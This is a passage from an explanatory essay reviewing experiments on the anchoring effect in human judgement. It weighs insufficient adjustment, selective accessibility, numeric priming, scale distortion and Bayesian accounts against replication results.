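| 1 | 180 | Estimate the lengths of rivers | About 2 minutes in total, or no limit | Large | None found |
| 2 | 290 | Mark distances between cities on a line | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds per question | Reversed | None found |
| 3 | 60 | Choose between two counts of the letter b in a grid | 1 second per question, or no limit | None found | None found |
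| 4 | 368 | Answer three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions | 7 seconds per question, or no limit | Large | None found |

When Röseler and colleagues pooled the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09. The studies vary a lot in how well they test the model, so this result may be weaker evidence against it than it looks.

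Studies 2 and 3 provide little evidence on whether time pressure strengthens anchoring, because neither produced the usual anchoring effect. In Study 2, higher anchors led to lower estimates. The hints stated whether the true distance was longer or shorter than the anchor, and participants may have taken them literally, unlike those in Many Labs. They may then have pointed somewhere in the middle of the range the hint left open on a line from 0 to 1,300 kilometres. Whatever the time limit, participants could mark their answer only in the last two seconds, so they may have felt equally rushed in every condition. Study 3 had 60 participants instead of the planned 100.

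Study 1 produced a very large anchoring effect. Estimates were on average 1,567 kilometres higher for rivers with high anchors than for rivers with low ones, although the rivers were about equally long. The difference was 1,629 kilometres in the group with a time limit and 1,507 in the group without, a gap that chance could easily explain. But it is doubtful that the limit hurried people's individual estimates. The group with the limit agreed much more with the statement "I felt time pressure", but the two groups agreed about equally with "I hurried up", which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main check.

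The completion times suggest why. People without a limit took a median of 266 seconds and nearly all answered all 30 questions, at about 9 seconds per river. People with a limit took 124 seconds, but most got through only 12 to 17 rivers, at roughly 7 to 10 seconds each. They seem to have responded to the deadline mainly by answering fewer questions. The main analysis used only the first six rivers, and people with a limit may have spent as long on those as everybody else did.

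Study 4 is the best test of the four. Participants saw another person's supposed answer for five seconds and then gave their own. Those with a time limit took 4.2 seconds on average and the others took 9.9, yet the anchoring effect was not significantly larger in the hurried group. However, the researchers excluded 52 people who had missed the seven-second deadline at least once. If these were the slowest adjusters, the exclusions removed the people the deadline should have affected most. Participants may also have treated the other person's answer as advice, and the weight they gave it would not necessarily depend on how long they had.

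None of the studies rewarded accuracy, and the experimenters supplied all the anchors. A participant with nothing to gain may accept the first tolerable value within a couple of seconds, so extra time would make no difference. The studies are therefore strongest as evidence against the idea that people in ordinary anchoring experiments are still adjusting away from the anchor when time runs out. They do not test whether extra time matters when people are paid for accuracy and adjust from a number they thought of themselves, such as 1776.

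Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the model, but they still think some adjustment model is the most promising explanation of anchoring. In earlier studies, people could report each step when asked, and researchers can write a model of steps as a formula and test it. Röseler and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that people only move away from the anchor. Someone might go from 0 to −20, decide this is too far and come back to −14. Cognitive load could then change how many steps people take without changing where they finish, which would make the failed replications less damaging to the model.

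Two-way adjustment would also fit the people who moved their bobcat estimates back towards human body temperature. But a model that lets people adjust in either direction predicts very little unless it specifies what makes them turn back. Simmons and colleagues propose that people turn back when they are unsure which way to adjust. This can't fully explain the missing time effect, because in three of their four studies Röseler and colleagues told participants which way to adjust.

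## The Brandenburg Gate experiments: whether the number works through memory

In a 1987 study of house valuations, estimates followed the price people had seen, even though it was never more than about 12 per cent away from the real listing price. If people stop adjusting at the first plausible value, an anchor that is already plausible should have no effect, because someone who finds $83,900 a reasonable price for a house has no reason to adjust away from it. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), used this objection to argue for selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor changes what people remember about the thing they are judging.

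### From the comparative question to the estimate

Suppose someone has to say whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin is taller or shorter than 150 metres. She doesn't know its height, so she considers whether it could be 150 metres and searches her memory for facts that would fit. She might recall that it dwarfs the crowds in photographs and has a chariot with four horses on top. She may still decide that the Gate is shorter than 150 metres, but the facts she has just used come to mind more easily than other facts she knows about it. When the experimenter asks for its height, she relies on them and guesses too high. If the anchor had been 25 metres, she would have looked for facts that fit a low gate and guessed lower.

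The theory combines two older ideas. The first, positive testing, is that people test a possibility mainly by looking for evidence that fits it. The second, semantic priming, is that people find it easier to use knowledge related to something they have just thought about. In a well-known demonstration, people recognised "robin" as a word faster if they had just seen "bird".

People can answer some comparative questions without such a search. Someone who believes that the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long can compare that figure with any anchor and then give the same figure as her estimate. If the question is whether the river is longer than 25,000 miles, she only needs to know that no river is that long. Strack and Mussweiler therefore limited their explanation to people who don't know the answer and who see an anchor that could be right.

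### Height and width

The experiments tested the theory by changing the second question. If a number works merely by being in mind, then 150 metres should affect an estimate of the Gate's width as much as an estimate of its height. If it works through the facts people recall, it should affect the width estimate less, because facts about height help little in estimating width.

Strack and Mussweiler recruited 32 students in a university cafeteria and gave each a chocolate bar for taking part. Half the students answered questions about the Gate and half about Cologne Cathedral. The instructions described the anchors as randomly selected. After the comparative question, some students estimated the same dimension and others a different one. For example, a student who had compared the Gate's height with 150 metres might then estimate its width. The table gives the average estimates in metres.

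| Second question | Gate, anchor 25 | Gate, anchor 150 | Cathedral, anchor 60 | Cathedral, anchor 320 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same dimension | 30.0 | 82.5 | 88.8 | 272.5 |
| Different dimension | 32.3 | 45.0 | 101.3 | 105.5 |

Changing the dimension reduced the gap between the high and low anchors from 52.5 to 12.7 metres for the Gate, and from about 184 to 4 metres for the cathedral. Each average comes from only about four people, but chance would rarely produce so large a reduction across both buildings.

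This result is good evidence against the idea that only the number matters, but weaker evidence that the number works through memory, because other explanations also predict it. A student who took 150 metres as a hint about the Gate's height, despite the instructions, would not take it as a hint about the width. And a student who adjusts from a starting value has little reason to start from a height when estimating a width.

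A second experiment, with 32 other students, changed the object being judged. Some students compared the Antarctic's average winter temperature with −20°C and others with −50°C. Those who then estimated the Antarctic temperature gave averages of −38.8°C and −51.5°C respectively, the usual anchoring effect. Those who estimated Hawaii's gave averages of 22.3°C and 23.3°C, a slight shift away from the anchor that psychologists call a contrast effect. Strack and Mussweiler proposed that people use facts about a very different object as a standard of comparison, so Hawaii seems warmer to someone who has been thinking about extreme cold.

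This explanation needs a principle beyond selective accessibility, which *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards* (Brewer and Chapman, 2003) describes as a model of movement towards the anchor. A one-degree difference between two groups of eight people gives the explanation little support, although a question about Aristotle and Kant showed the same pattern.

### Reaction times and car names

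If people search their memory to answer the comparative question, the search should take time but make the estimate that follows faster. Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 67 students who answered on a computer. Some anchors were plausible and others were absurd, such as a length of 45,000 kilometres for the river Elbe.

The students typically took about 7.2 seconds to compare the object with a plausible anchor and 6.5 seconds with an absurd one. They then took 4.4 seconds to make the estimate after a plausible anchor and 6.6 seconds after an absurd one. With plausible anchors, slower comparisons tended to precede faster estimates, though the correlation was only −0.21. With absurd anchors there was practically no correlation.

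These times fit the theory, but a simpler possible explanation is that people given a plausible anchor can quickly answer with a number close to it. Someone who believes the Elbe could be 890 kilometres long can do this, while someone given 45,000 kilometres has to think of an answer herself.

The absurd anchors also affected estimates at least as much as the plausible ones. Students who had considered whether Gandhi reached 9 estimated on average that he lived to 50, while those who had considered 140 estimated 67. According to the theory, people can answer either question without searching for facts about Gandhi, so something else must produce the effect. Strack and Mussweiler suggested that people might move from an absurd anchor to the nearest plausible value and then test that value against their memory. If so, explaining some of the largest anchoring effects requires insufficient adjustment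 as well as selective accessibility.

The most direct evidence for activated knowledge came from a word-recognition task in Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). Participants first considered whether the average German car cost more or less than an anchor of either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. They then saw strings of letters and had to decide as fast as possible whether each one was a word. They recognised words associated with expensive cars, such as Mercedes and BMW, faster after the high anchor, and words associated with cheaper cars, such as VW, faster after the low one. The comparison had apparently activated knowledge consistent with the anchor, which is the step the theory places between the comparison and the estimate.

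### Looking for the activated knowledge again

That result did not replicate. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) examined the word-recognition task as a possible "signature test" for selective accessibility. They found no sign of the activated knowledge in four experiments with the task or in a fifth that used a different method. They concluded that the test's theoretical basis was shaky and advised other researchers not to use it to detect selective accessibility.

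If the test is a poor one, its failure weakens the evidence for the theory more than it weakens the theory itself. The test could mislead in either direction. A price of 40,000 marks might make people think of a Mercedes because a Mercedes costs about that much, even if they never consider whether the average car does. Someone who does consider this might think of what her parents paid for their last car, which would not help her recognise "BMW".

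The psychologist Štěpán Bahník tried a more natural way to find out what people have in mind. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), participants compared something with an anchor and then named an example from its category, such as a car. If a high anchor brings expensive cars to mind, people who saw a high anchor should name more expensive cars than people who saw a low one. The examples were not biased towards the anchor, but people whose examples had higher values also gave higher estimates.

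Bahník took this as evidence that people use the knowledge they have in mind, but not that the anchor determines which knowledge comes to mind. The evidence that people use this knowledge is weaker than it looks, because someone who already believes that cars are expensive will probably both name an expensive car and give a high estimate. The lack of evidence that the anchor affects what comes to mind is a bigger problem for the theory, which depends on the anchor changing what people think of. However, a single example is a crude measure of everything a person has in mind, and people may name whatever is most typical.

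Bahník had earlier defended the theory with Strack. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016), they reasoned that an anchor should have no effect if it brings to mind only what people would have thought of anyway. Someone who considers whether New York's average annual temperature is above 102°F will think of hot summer days. That should raise her estimate of the winter temperature but not of the summer temperature, since a question about summer makes everyone think of summer days. A low anchor should lower estimates for summer but not for winter.

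They tested this online with about 600 people in each experiment. The table shows the average estimates, leaving out the highest and lowest fifth of the answers.

| Comparative question | Estimate | No anchor | Low anchor | High anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average new car: $1,000 or $100,000? | Price of a new small city car | $17,157 | $17,923 | $21,354 |
| New York's annual temperature: −4°F or 102°F? | Winter temperature | 29.5°F | 30.4°F | 35.1°F |
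| New York's annual temperature: −4°F or 102°F? | Summer temperature | 82.7°F | 78.4°F | 81.5°F |

All three rows fit the prediction, but the anchors that had no effect were also closer to people's ordinary estimates. The low anchor lowered summer estimates by 4.3 degrees, about 5 per cent of the distance to −4. If the high anchor had moved them by the same proportion of its distance, it would have raised them by only 1 degree, which the experiment could easily have missed. Distance explains the car prices less well. If the low anchor had moved estimates by the same proportion of its distance as the high anchor did, it would have lowered them by about $800, but they were almost $800 higher than without an anchor.

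A third experiment dealt with the distance problem by keeping both the anchor and the quantity being estimated the same. People who considered whether New York's *summer* temperature was above 102°F estimated it at 85.5°F, compared with 82.2°F without an anchor. Those who considered whether the *annual* temperature was above 102°F estimated the summer temperature at 82.4°F. With about 200 people in each group, this is a much larger version of the Brandenburg Gate result, but it leaves the same ambiguity, because a question about summers above 102°F is a better hint that summers are hot than a question about the whole year.

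Röseler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the selective accessibility model "has been falsified". That is a fair conclusion from the car-name results, and nobody has since shown that an anchor changes what people recall. But Bahník and Strack's results still need an explanation, and the car prices are especially hard for the rival theories to explain.

### Numbers that people merely see or copy

A simpler explanation would be that a number influences an estimate just by being in mind. Someone who has to produce a figure might use the first one that occurs to her, or one near it, and a number she has recently seen is more likely to occur to her first. Psychologists call this numeric priming. It requires no comparative question and no facts about the object.

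In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston and colleagues reported five studies supporting this idea. In one, some participants copied five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579, and others copied five pages of words. All then estimated how many students at the University of Virginia would get cancer in the next 40 years. Those who had copied the numbers gave higher estimates. Wilson and colleagues called this basic anchoring, and concluded that it occurs if people pay enough attention to the number.

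Other researchers found basic anchoring less dependable. Brewer and Chapman published a follow-up, *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect*, in 2002. Mussweiler and colleagues accepted the result but proposed that people who have copied the numbers spontaneously compare the cancer figure with them. This would preserve the selective accessibility explanation, but it assumes a comparison that participants were not asked to make and that no one observed.

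They also argued against numeric priming as an explanation of ordinary anchoring. People see arbitrary numbers all day, and each new number should displace the one before. Yet in a 2001 study by Mussweiler, a comparative question still affected estimates a week later. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, made a similar point within a single session. His participants compared thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on the same scale, and their later estimate of each object still moved towards that object's own anchor. This should not happen if only the latest number in mind matters.

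Critcher and Gilovich (2008) went further than Wilson and colleagues by using incidental anchors that were part of the scene. They asked people how likely a fictitious college football player was to tackle the opposing quarterback in a playoff game. People who saw the player wearing number 94 thought the tackle more likely than those who saw him wearing 54. Critcher and Gilovich reported a similar result for numbers in names, such as a phone called P17 or P97.

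Larger studies did not support this. In a second Many Labs project in 2018, Klein and colleagues retested incidental anchors and found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021). At that size, a random person who saw the high number would give a higher answer than a random person who saw the low one about 51 times in 100. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) ran new studies, pooled the published ones, and also found little sign of an effect. They suggested that the earlier results might come from questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. Pooled estimates for incidental anchors depend on how researchers correct for unpublished failures.

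Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, singles out one better-supported finding. In an auction of 1,477 classic cars, bids for one car rose with the price of the car before it, by the equivalent of about 0.2 standard deviations. But bidders had good reason to pay attention to the previous price, unlike a jersey number, because it may have indicated how much other bidders could spend.

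### Numbers that nobody is supposed to see

Two studies reported that anchors work even when they flash by too fast for people to notice. Mussweiler and Englich (2005) asked participants to concentrate on a computer screen for a minute while thinking about the price of a mid-range car. A high or a low price appeared ten times, for 33 milliseconds each time, hidden among flickering symbols. Participants shown the high price gave higher estimates. A year later, Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen flashed a 10 or a 90 for 17 milliseconds and then asked how likely a lung disease was to return to India within a year. They found an effect only among people who had to answer quickly, whereas Mussweiler and Englich had told their participants to take their time.

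To settle the contradiction, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues repeated both experiments with larger samples (*Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, 2021). The table gives the anchoring effects in standard deviations, with a minus sign where the high anchor led to lower estimates.

| Original study | Hurried? | Original effect (people) | Replication (people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mussweiler and Englich, two experiments | No | 0.69 (76) | −0.15 (165) |
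| Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen | No | −0.28 (about 31) | 0.23 (79) |
| Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen | Yes | 0.87 (about 31) | 0.10 (91) |

None of the replication effects differed reliably from zero. The original evidence was also weak, because the three key results had p-values of 0.025, 0.041 and 0.050, all close to the conventional limit of 0.05. Studies of a real and sizeable effect should produce some much smaller values.

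Both replications had problems. In the first, some participants worked on their own computers at home, and when Röseler and colleagues later asked them to identify the flashed numbers, they got 5.73 out of 10 right on average, slightly better than guessing, so some of them could see the anchors. If anything, this should have made an effect easier to find, unless people who noticed the numbers tried to resist them. In the second replication, the pandemic forced the researchers to test 59 of the 170 participants online. The replications could not rule out a very small effect, but there is no longer any good evidence for one.

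The two Many Labs projects show that the way a number is presented matters a great deal. In the first project, numbers in statements about the quantity people had to estimate shifted their answers by more than a standard deviation, whereas incidental numbers in the second hardly shifted answers. The tasks also differed in other ways, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Röseler and colleagues likewise concluded that people probably have to consider the anchor as a possible answer. Participants in the first Many Labs project did not have to answer a comparative question, so it may be enough that the number clearly refers to the thing they are judging.

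Comparing an object with another object, rather than with a number, does not seem to be enough to produce anchoring either. *Variations on anchoring* (2019) retested an earlier finding that such comparisons have no anchoring effect, and again found none. Under selective accessibility, we would expect some effect, because comparing a giraffe with an elephant should also bring to mind facts about how heavy giraffes are.

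The comparison matters, but this does not prove that it works through memory. It would also matter if, as Tam (2014) proposed, people first decide whether the true value is greater or less than the anchor and then give an estimate consistent with that decision. But consistency alone limits an estimate only weakly. Someone who has decided that the Gate is shorter than 150 metres can say 140 or 14 without contradicting themselves.

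### Reasoning soundly from a biased sample

If a number shifted judgements merely by being in mind, the anchoring effect would plainly be an error, since a player's jersey number is no evidence about whether he will make a tackle. It is harder to say whether selective accessibility is an error, because everything the person relies on may be true and relevant.

Suppose someone knows ten facts about the Brandenburg Gate. Five suggest a height of 40 metres and five suggest 20. If she considered them all equally, she would say 30. After the high anchor she recalls four of the "tall" facts and one of the others, which average 36. After the low anchor she recalls one "tall" fact and four of the others, which average 24. She reasons equally well from the recalled facts in both cases, and the 12-metre difference comes entirely from which facts she recalled.

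A Bayesian would still say that the participant makes a mistake by treating the facts she recalls as a fair sample of what she knows. Those facts are evidence about the Gate's height only to the extent that she would have recalled different ones if the height had been different. If a question about 150 metres makes people think of tall-sounding facts about almost any monument, recalling such facts should change her estimate very little.

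It is less clear that she could have done better. A juror knows which side is speaking, but Strack and Mussweiler point out that people produce the biased information themselves and may not notice that anything has influenced them. The search itself was also reasonable. Strack and Mussweiler cite the view that positive testing is a rational, general way to test a hypothesis, and they think it improves answers to the comparative question. People go wrong when they reuse the results of that search for a different question. A new search would take more effort, which may or may not be worth it.

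People do seem able to recover some of the missing facts when prompted. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer published experiments in 2000, some with experts in a real-world setting, in which listing arguments against the anchor reduced its effect. Selective accessibility predicts this, though the same exercise might also help someone who had adjusted too little or had taken the anchor for a hint. If the theory is right, the person who said 36 metres and the person who said 24 could also correct each other by comparing what they remembered, whereas they would have no facts to exchange if the number had simply stuck in their minds.

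## Wolves and giraffes: whether beliefs change or only the use of the scale

Insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility both imply that an anchor changes what a person believes about the object. In 2012, Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed that an anchor often changes only how the person uses the answer scale. They argued that this scale distortion occurs even when the scale has fixed units, such as pounds, metres or calories.

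### A smaller number for the same giraffe

Suppose someone pictures a giraffe, and 1,000 pounds seems about right for it. If she has just estimated that a wolf weighs 100 pounds, 1,000 pounds sounds enormous, too much for the animal she has in mind, so she writes 800 instead. If she had thought about a whale first, 1,000 would have sounded small, and she might have written 1,300 while picturing the same giraffe.

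This contrast effect changes how large the numbers seem. If the wolf instead made the giraffe seem heavier, she would give a higher estimate.

### Pounds, tons and feet

Frederick and Mochon left out the comparative question and had participants estimate one quantity and then another, a design known as sequential anchoring. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016) describes four of these studies, in which the first estimate affected the second only if both were on the same scale. People who had estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds gave higher estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but those who had estimated the whale's in tons did not. Estimating a wolf's weight did not affect estimates of a giraffe's height either.

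The key test compares people who estimate a whale's weight in tons with people who estimate it in pounds. Both groups have thought about the same huge animal, so if that thought changed how people pictured a giraffe, the unit used for the whale should make no difference.

Harris and Speekenbrink got the same result with an elephant in place of the whale. People who estimated only the giraffe's weight gave an average of 1,131 pounds. Those who had first estimated the elephant's weight in pounds averaged 1,488, about a third of a standard deviation higher, and those who had first estimated it in tons averaged 1,065. Each group had more than 160 people.

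Mochon and Frederick (2013), in *Anchoring in sequential judgments*, found that an anchor price affected estimates of a camera's price about as much when people had compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device as when they had compared it with the price of the camera. This is hard to explain by selective accessibility, because facts about GPS devices are of little use for pricing a camera.

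In another of their studies, people who had considered whether a camera costs more or less than $900 estimated its price at $376 on average, compared with $164 for those who had considered $6. When people instead compared the camera with a washing machine worth about $900 or a pack of batteries worth about $6, the average estimates were $189 and $158, and the difference was not significant.

They also found that estimating a raccoon's weight affected estimates of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight did not. This fits the theory less well. If the first estimate changes how heavy a pound seems, it is unclear why it should matter whether the first thing estimated was an animal.

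Sequential anchoring itself replicates. In *Variations on anchoring*, 388 Czech participants answered questions on scales such as kilograms and kilometres per hour. Their estimates were about 0.25 standard deviations higher after a high first object than after a low one. That is far smaller than the effects of more than one standard deviation in the first Many Labs project, so sequential anchoring may be only a small part of the effect in the standard design.

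The effect disappeared when participants first imagined both a light and a heavy object on a numerical scale. The two objects may have acted as reference points that stopped the scale from shifting. They seem less likely to have acted as opposite anchors that cancelled each other out, because an opposite anchor would be expected to change the estimate of the first object too, and imagining the scale did not.

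### Whether a distorted scale is a mistake

When people rate the heaviness of animals from 1 to 7, the numbers have no fixed meaning, so it is reasonable to give a giraffe a 7 after a series of dogs and a 4 after a series of whales. A pound, however, always weighs the same. If 1,000 pounds seems heavier to someone after she estimates a wolf's weight, she may still be right about giraffes, but she is now wrong about pounds, and the estimate gave her no evidence about pounds. Scale distortion therefore leaves her belief about the object intact but makes her understanding of the unit unstable.

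As with the crane ordered for the bell, the practical harm comes from using the number. A vet who has been thinking about wolves and enters her estimate of a giraffe's weight into a dosage calculator will give the giraffe too little sedative. One experiment on pricing noise found that anchors left people's rankings of annoyances unchanged, but a seller who names a lower minimum may still be paid less, because the price is often the decision itself.

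Harris and Speekenbrink mention another explanation of why the scale matters, proposed by Harvey in 2011. In many series, such as daily temperatures, each value tends to be close to the one before, so keeping a forecast near the last value is sensible. People may apply this habit to any two numbers that share a scale. On this account, the habit is rational where people learned it but misapplied to wolves and giraffes, and the explanation doesn't require the scale to be distorted.

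### Twelve questions in between

If an anchor works by distorting the scale, the distortion must last until people give their estimate. The GPS result supports this, because participants considered the anchor before they knew they would have to price a camera. If people consider another number on the same scale before estimating, that number should distort the scale again and remove most of the first anchor's effect.

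Bahník tested this prediction with his thirteen anchors. A device like a slot machine drew a number from 1 to 1,000 for each of thirteen objects, including the Eiffel Tower and a football field. The 512 participants first compared every object with its number in metres, then estimated their sizes in the same order. Twelve questions about other objects therefore separated each comparison from its estimate.

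Moving an object's own anchor from 1 to 1,000 raised the estimate by 234 metres on average, and the effect appeared for all thirteen objects. The previous object's anchor had an effect of only 18 metres, which chance could explain. The participants' previous answer, the last number they had considered, had a small effect at most. An extra 1,000 metres in that answer went with about 35 extra metres in the next, and this may only reflect a tendency to give similar answers in a row.

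A defender of scale distortion has three replies. The first is that participants formed an estimate during the comparison, while the scale was distorted, and later remembered it. Bahník objects that this conflicts with the GPS result, because people cannot estimate a camera's price before anyone has mentioned the camera. But they might form estimates early when they can and otherwise rely on a distorted scale.

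Participants might instead have remembered the anchors, so that each one distorted the scale again when its object came up. To do that, they would have had to remember thirteen random numbers and match them to the right objects. Bahník did not test their memory, but he cites a study of prices by Yoon and Fong in which people who remembered the anchor correctly showed no larger effect than people who did not.

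The remaining reply is that each object had its own scale, so nothing had displaced its anchor. But the objects included the Eiffel Tower, the Burj Khalifa and the Great Pyramid, and participants judged the height of each in metres. If these do not share a scale, it is hard to see why raccoons and giraffes should.

Bahník's experiment shows that standard anchoring can occur even when the scale is not distorted at the time people answer. It does not rule out that scales sometimes shift, and he accepts that scale distortion explains sequential anchoring better than rival theories do. Bahník and Strack's temperature experiment also suggests that standard anchoring can occur without such distortion. An anchor of 102°F raised estimates of New York's summer temperature only if people had compared it with the summer temperature rather than the annual one. The number and the scale were the same in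 both cases, and the two temperatures are surely at least as closely related as a camera and a GPS device.

### Anchors on a different scale

Harris and Speekenbrink looked for anchoring between scales by restoring the comparative question. In their elephant experiment, some participants estimated the elephant's weight, said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant, and then estimated the giraffe's weight. They put the giraffe at 1,593 pounds if they had given the elephant's weight in pounds and 1,588 pounds if they had given it in tons, so the unit no longer mattered once they had made the comparison.

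The result for tons depends on excluding five people who put the giraffe at less than 10 pounds. Excluding them is reasonable, since they were probably still answering in tons. A defender of scale distortion can reply that people converted the elephant's weight from tons to pounds to compare the animals, and that the figure in pounds then distorted their use of the scale. Harris and Speekenbrink accept that this is possible.

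Harris and Speekenbrink therefore tried two quantities with no simple conversion between them. In their second experiment, 322 people estimated a giraffe's height in feet. Those who had first estimated a wolf's weight in pounds and said whether a giraffe weighs more gave an average of 16.5 feet, compared with 19.8 feet for those who had estimated only the height. Frederick suggested to the researchers that, because tall animals tend to be heavy, people could work out a rough height from the weight, which could then distort their use of the height scale. The researchers consider this less likely than the simpler explanation that people pictured a smaller giraffe.

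Their third experiment raises a more serious doubt. Spinning wheels produced a weight of either about 100 or about 4,000 pounds, and participants said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than that before estimating its height. The average estimate was 15.3 feet after the low anchor and 15.7 after the high one, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who saw no anchor averaged 17.1. Perhaps any question about a giraffe's weight makes people guess a lower height. That could also explain at least some of the drop in the second experiment, which had no high anchor to compare with the wolf.

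In the fourth experiment, about 600 people imagined that they had received a credit card bill for $1,937.28 and decided how much to repay. Among those who did not repay everything, the average was $340 when the bill showed no minimum payment, $221 when it showed a minimum of $38.74, and $232 when it showed the minimum as 2 per cent. Changing the scale from dollars to a percentage reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, 2 per cent of $1,937 is easy to work out, and a minimum payment is not an arbitrary number, since people may take it as a hint about what a sensible customer pays.

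Of the four experiments, only the two on height rule out a simple conversion between units. Neither of those two shows that high and low anchors lead to different answers on another scale.

### Judging proportions in plain sight

An anchor might also change how well people can tell quantities apart. Garcia-Marques and Fernandes (2023), in *Perceptual anchoring effects*, showed each participant 49 pictures in which some feature made up between 20 and 80 per cent of the display. Participants said whether the proportion was above or below an anchor and then estimated the proportion. The researchers measured separately how readily participants answered "larger" and how well they distinguished proportions, and found that anchors changed both.

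If the anchor changed only how people labelled the pictures, and not how they saw them, people should have been able to tell the pictures apart as well as before. A defender of the labelling explanation could answer that the anchor may shift some labels more than others. If it pushes the labels for 40 and 50 per cent closer together, people will seem worse at telling those pictures apart even if they see the difference clearly.

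### Percentages and words

Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, conclude that their results contradict scale distortion. They used anchors to change Israelis' beliefs about the economy and about charitable giving, to study what those beliefs cause. People who considered whether the chance of a recession was above or below 80 per cent gave estimates 16 percentage points higher than people who considered 10 per cent. When 895 participants answered again without anchors, an average of 8.8 days later, a difference of 4.7 points remained.

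A momentary distortion of the scale could not last nine days. But these participants had already stated an estimate in the first session, and may have remembered it or chosen a similar figure. The same reply applies to Bahník's experiment, but it is stronger here because Bahník's participants had only compared an object with its anchor, and had not yet estimated it, before they answered questions about other objects.

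The researchers also found that anchors did not affect unrelated beliefs. This is weak evidence against scale distortion, because most of these tests changed the scale, for example from a percentage to an amount in shekels, and scale distortion also predicts no effect when the scale changes. The one test that stayed on a percentage scale used recession anchors, which had moved the recession estimates themselves by only 3.5 points.

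Another of their results fits scale distortion well. After estimating the chance of a recession, participants answered four questions about unemployment and their finances, two in percentages and two by choosing a phrase such as "somewhat increase". The table shows how much the answers differed between people whose recession estimates were 10 points apart for any reason, and how much they changed when the anchors moved the estimates by 10 points. Higher scores on the verbal questions mean more optimism.

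| Question | Form of answer | Difference for any reason | Change due to anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National unemployment | Percentage | 6.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Own unemployment | Percentage | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |
| National unemployment | Five phrases | −0.14 | −0.004 |
| Household finances | Seven phrases | −0.13 | 0.03 |

People who thought a recession likely were more pessimistic on all four questions. Yet when an anchor had raised their recession estimate, they became more pessimistic only in the answers they gave as percentages. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues suggest that the verbal results may differ from those of an earlier American study because the economic situation was different, or because that study gave people experts' forecasts. Neither suggestion explains why the same people's percentages moved while their verbal answers did not. Participants may have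 kept their percentages consistent with one another, but even then the anchor changed the numbers they gave more than it changed what they expected to happen.

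## Estate agents and judges: whether the number is treated as information

Most participants in the experiments described so far knew little about the quantities they were estimating, and nothing depended on their answers. Estate agents and judges choose figures as part of their work, and other people can be harmed when those figures are wrong. Anchors influence both groups too. An estate agent usually sees a price that somebody chose for that house, while one group of German lawyers got their number from a pair of dice. If people follow numbers only because they treat them as information, the agents may have been reasoning well, but the dice should have had no effect on the lawyers.

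### A house with two listing prices

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and students to look round a house and estimate its value. Participants received a ten-page booklet that, according to Mussweiler and colleagues, contained all the information that matters for pricing a house. The booklet listed the house at $65,900 for some participants and $83,900 for others. The higher price led to higher valuations among both agents and students.

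In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman gives an anchoring index of 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for the students. At an index of 0.41, an $18,000 difference in listing price moves valuations by about $7,400. He reports that the students admitted the price had influenced them, while the agents denied it. An agent who deliberately used the price as evidence ought to be able to say so, so the denial suggests that the agents were unaware of its influence. But they may instead have been unwilling to admit it because they thought it unprofessional to rely on a seller's figure.

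The agents may have been right to consider the listing price. Owners know about problems such as a damp cellar or noisy neighbours, and an owner who asks far too much may wait months for a buyer. An agent who can't see why a house is so cheap may reasonably suspect that something is wrong with it. But whoever sets a listing price looks mostly at facts that were already in the booklet, so an agent who has allowed for those facts and then moves towards the listing price is partly counting them twice.

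The agents had no reason to think that researchers had tampered with the price. If they gave it the weight that a real listing price warrants, their reasoning was sound and the deception caused their errors.

Later studies of property professionals disagree about the size of the effect. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 0.67 for agents. In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, Diaz (1997) gave some appraisers an anonymous expert's earlier valuation. Their own valuations shifted towards it, but chance could explain the shift. This is odd if professionals weigh numbers by their value as evidence, because another expert's valuation should be better evidence than a seller's asking price. But Diaz's result doesn't rule out that the earlier valuation influenced the appraisers.

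### How much weight a number deserves

A simple model shows how much weight a listing price should get. Suppose an agent's beliefs about the value of a house, before she sees the price, follow a bell curve. Suppose also that listing prices equal the true value plus a random error, which averages zero, follows a bell curve and is unrelated to her own errors. Bayes' rule then gives her new estimate:

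estimate = prior mean + w × (anchor − prior mean)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior mean is the estimate she would have given without the anchor. The prior variance is the square of the standard deviation of her beliefs, so it is large if she is unsure. The noise variance is the square of the standard deviation of the errors in listing prices. The weight w is close to 1 when she knows little and the price is reliable, and it falls towards 0 as she knows more and the price becomes less reliable.

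In this model w is also the anchoring index. If two agents with the same prior beliefs see different prices, their estimates will differ by w times the gap between the prices, and the index is that difference divided by the gap. An index of 0.41 means that agents treated listing prices as about 1.2 times as uncertain as their own judgement. If they thought their own valuations were typically wrong by $6,000, they acted as if listing prices were typically wrong by about $7,200. They were hardly gullible, since they trusted the listing price less than their own judgement. An index of 0.67 would mean that they trusted the listing price more.

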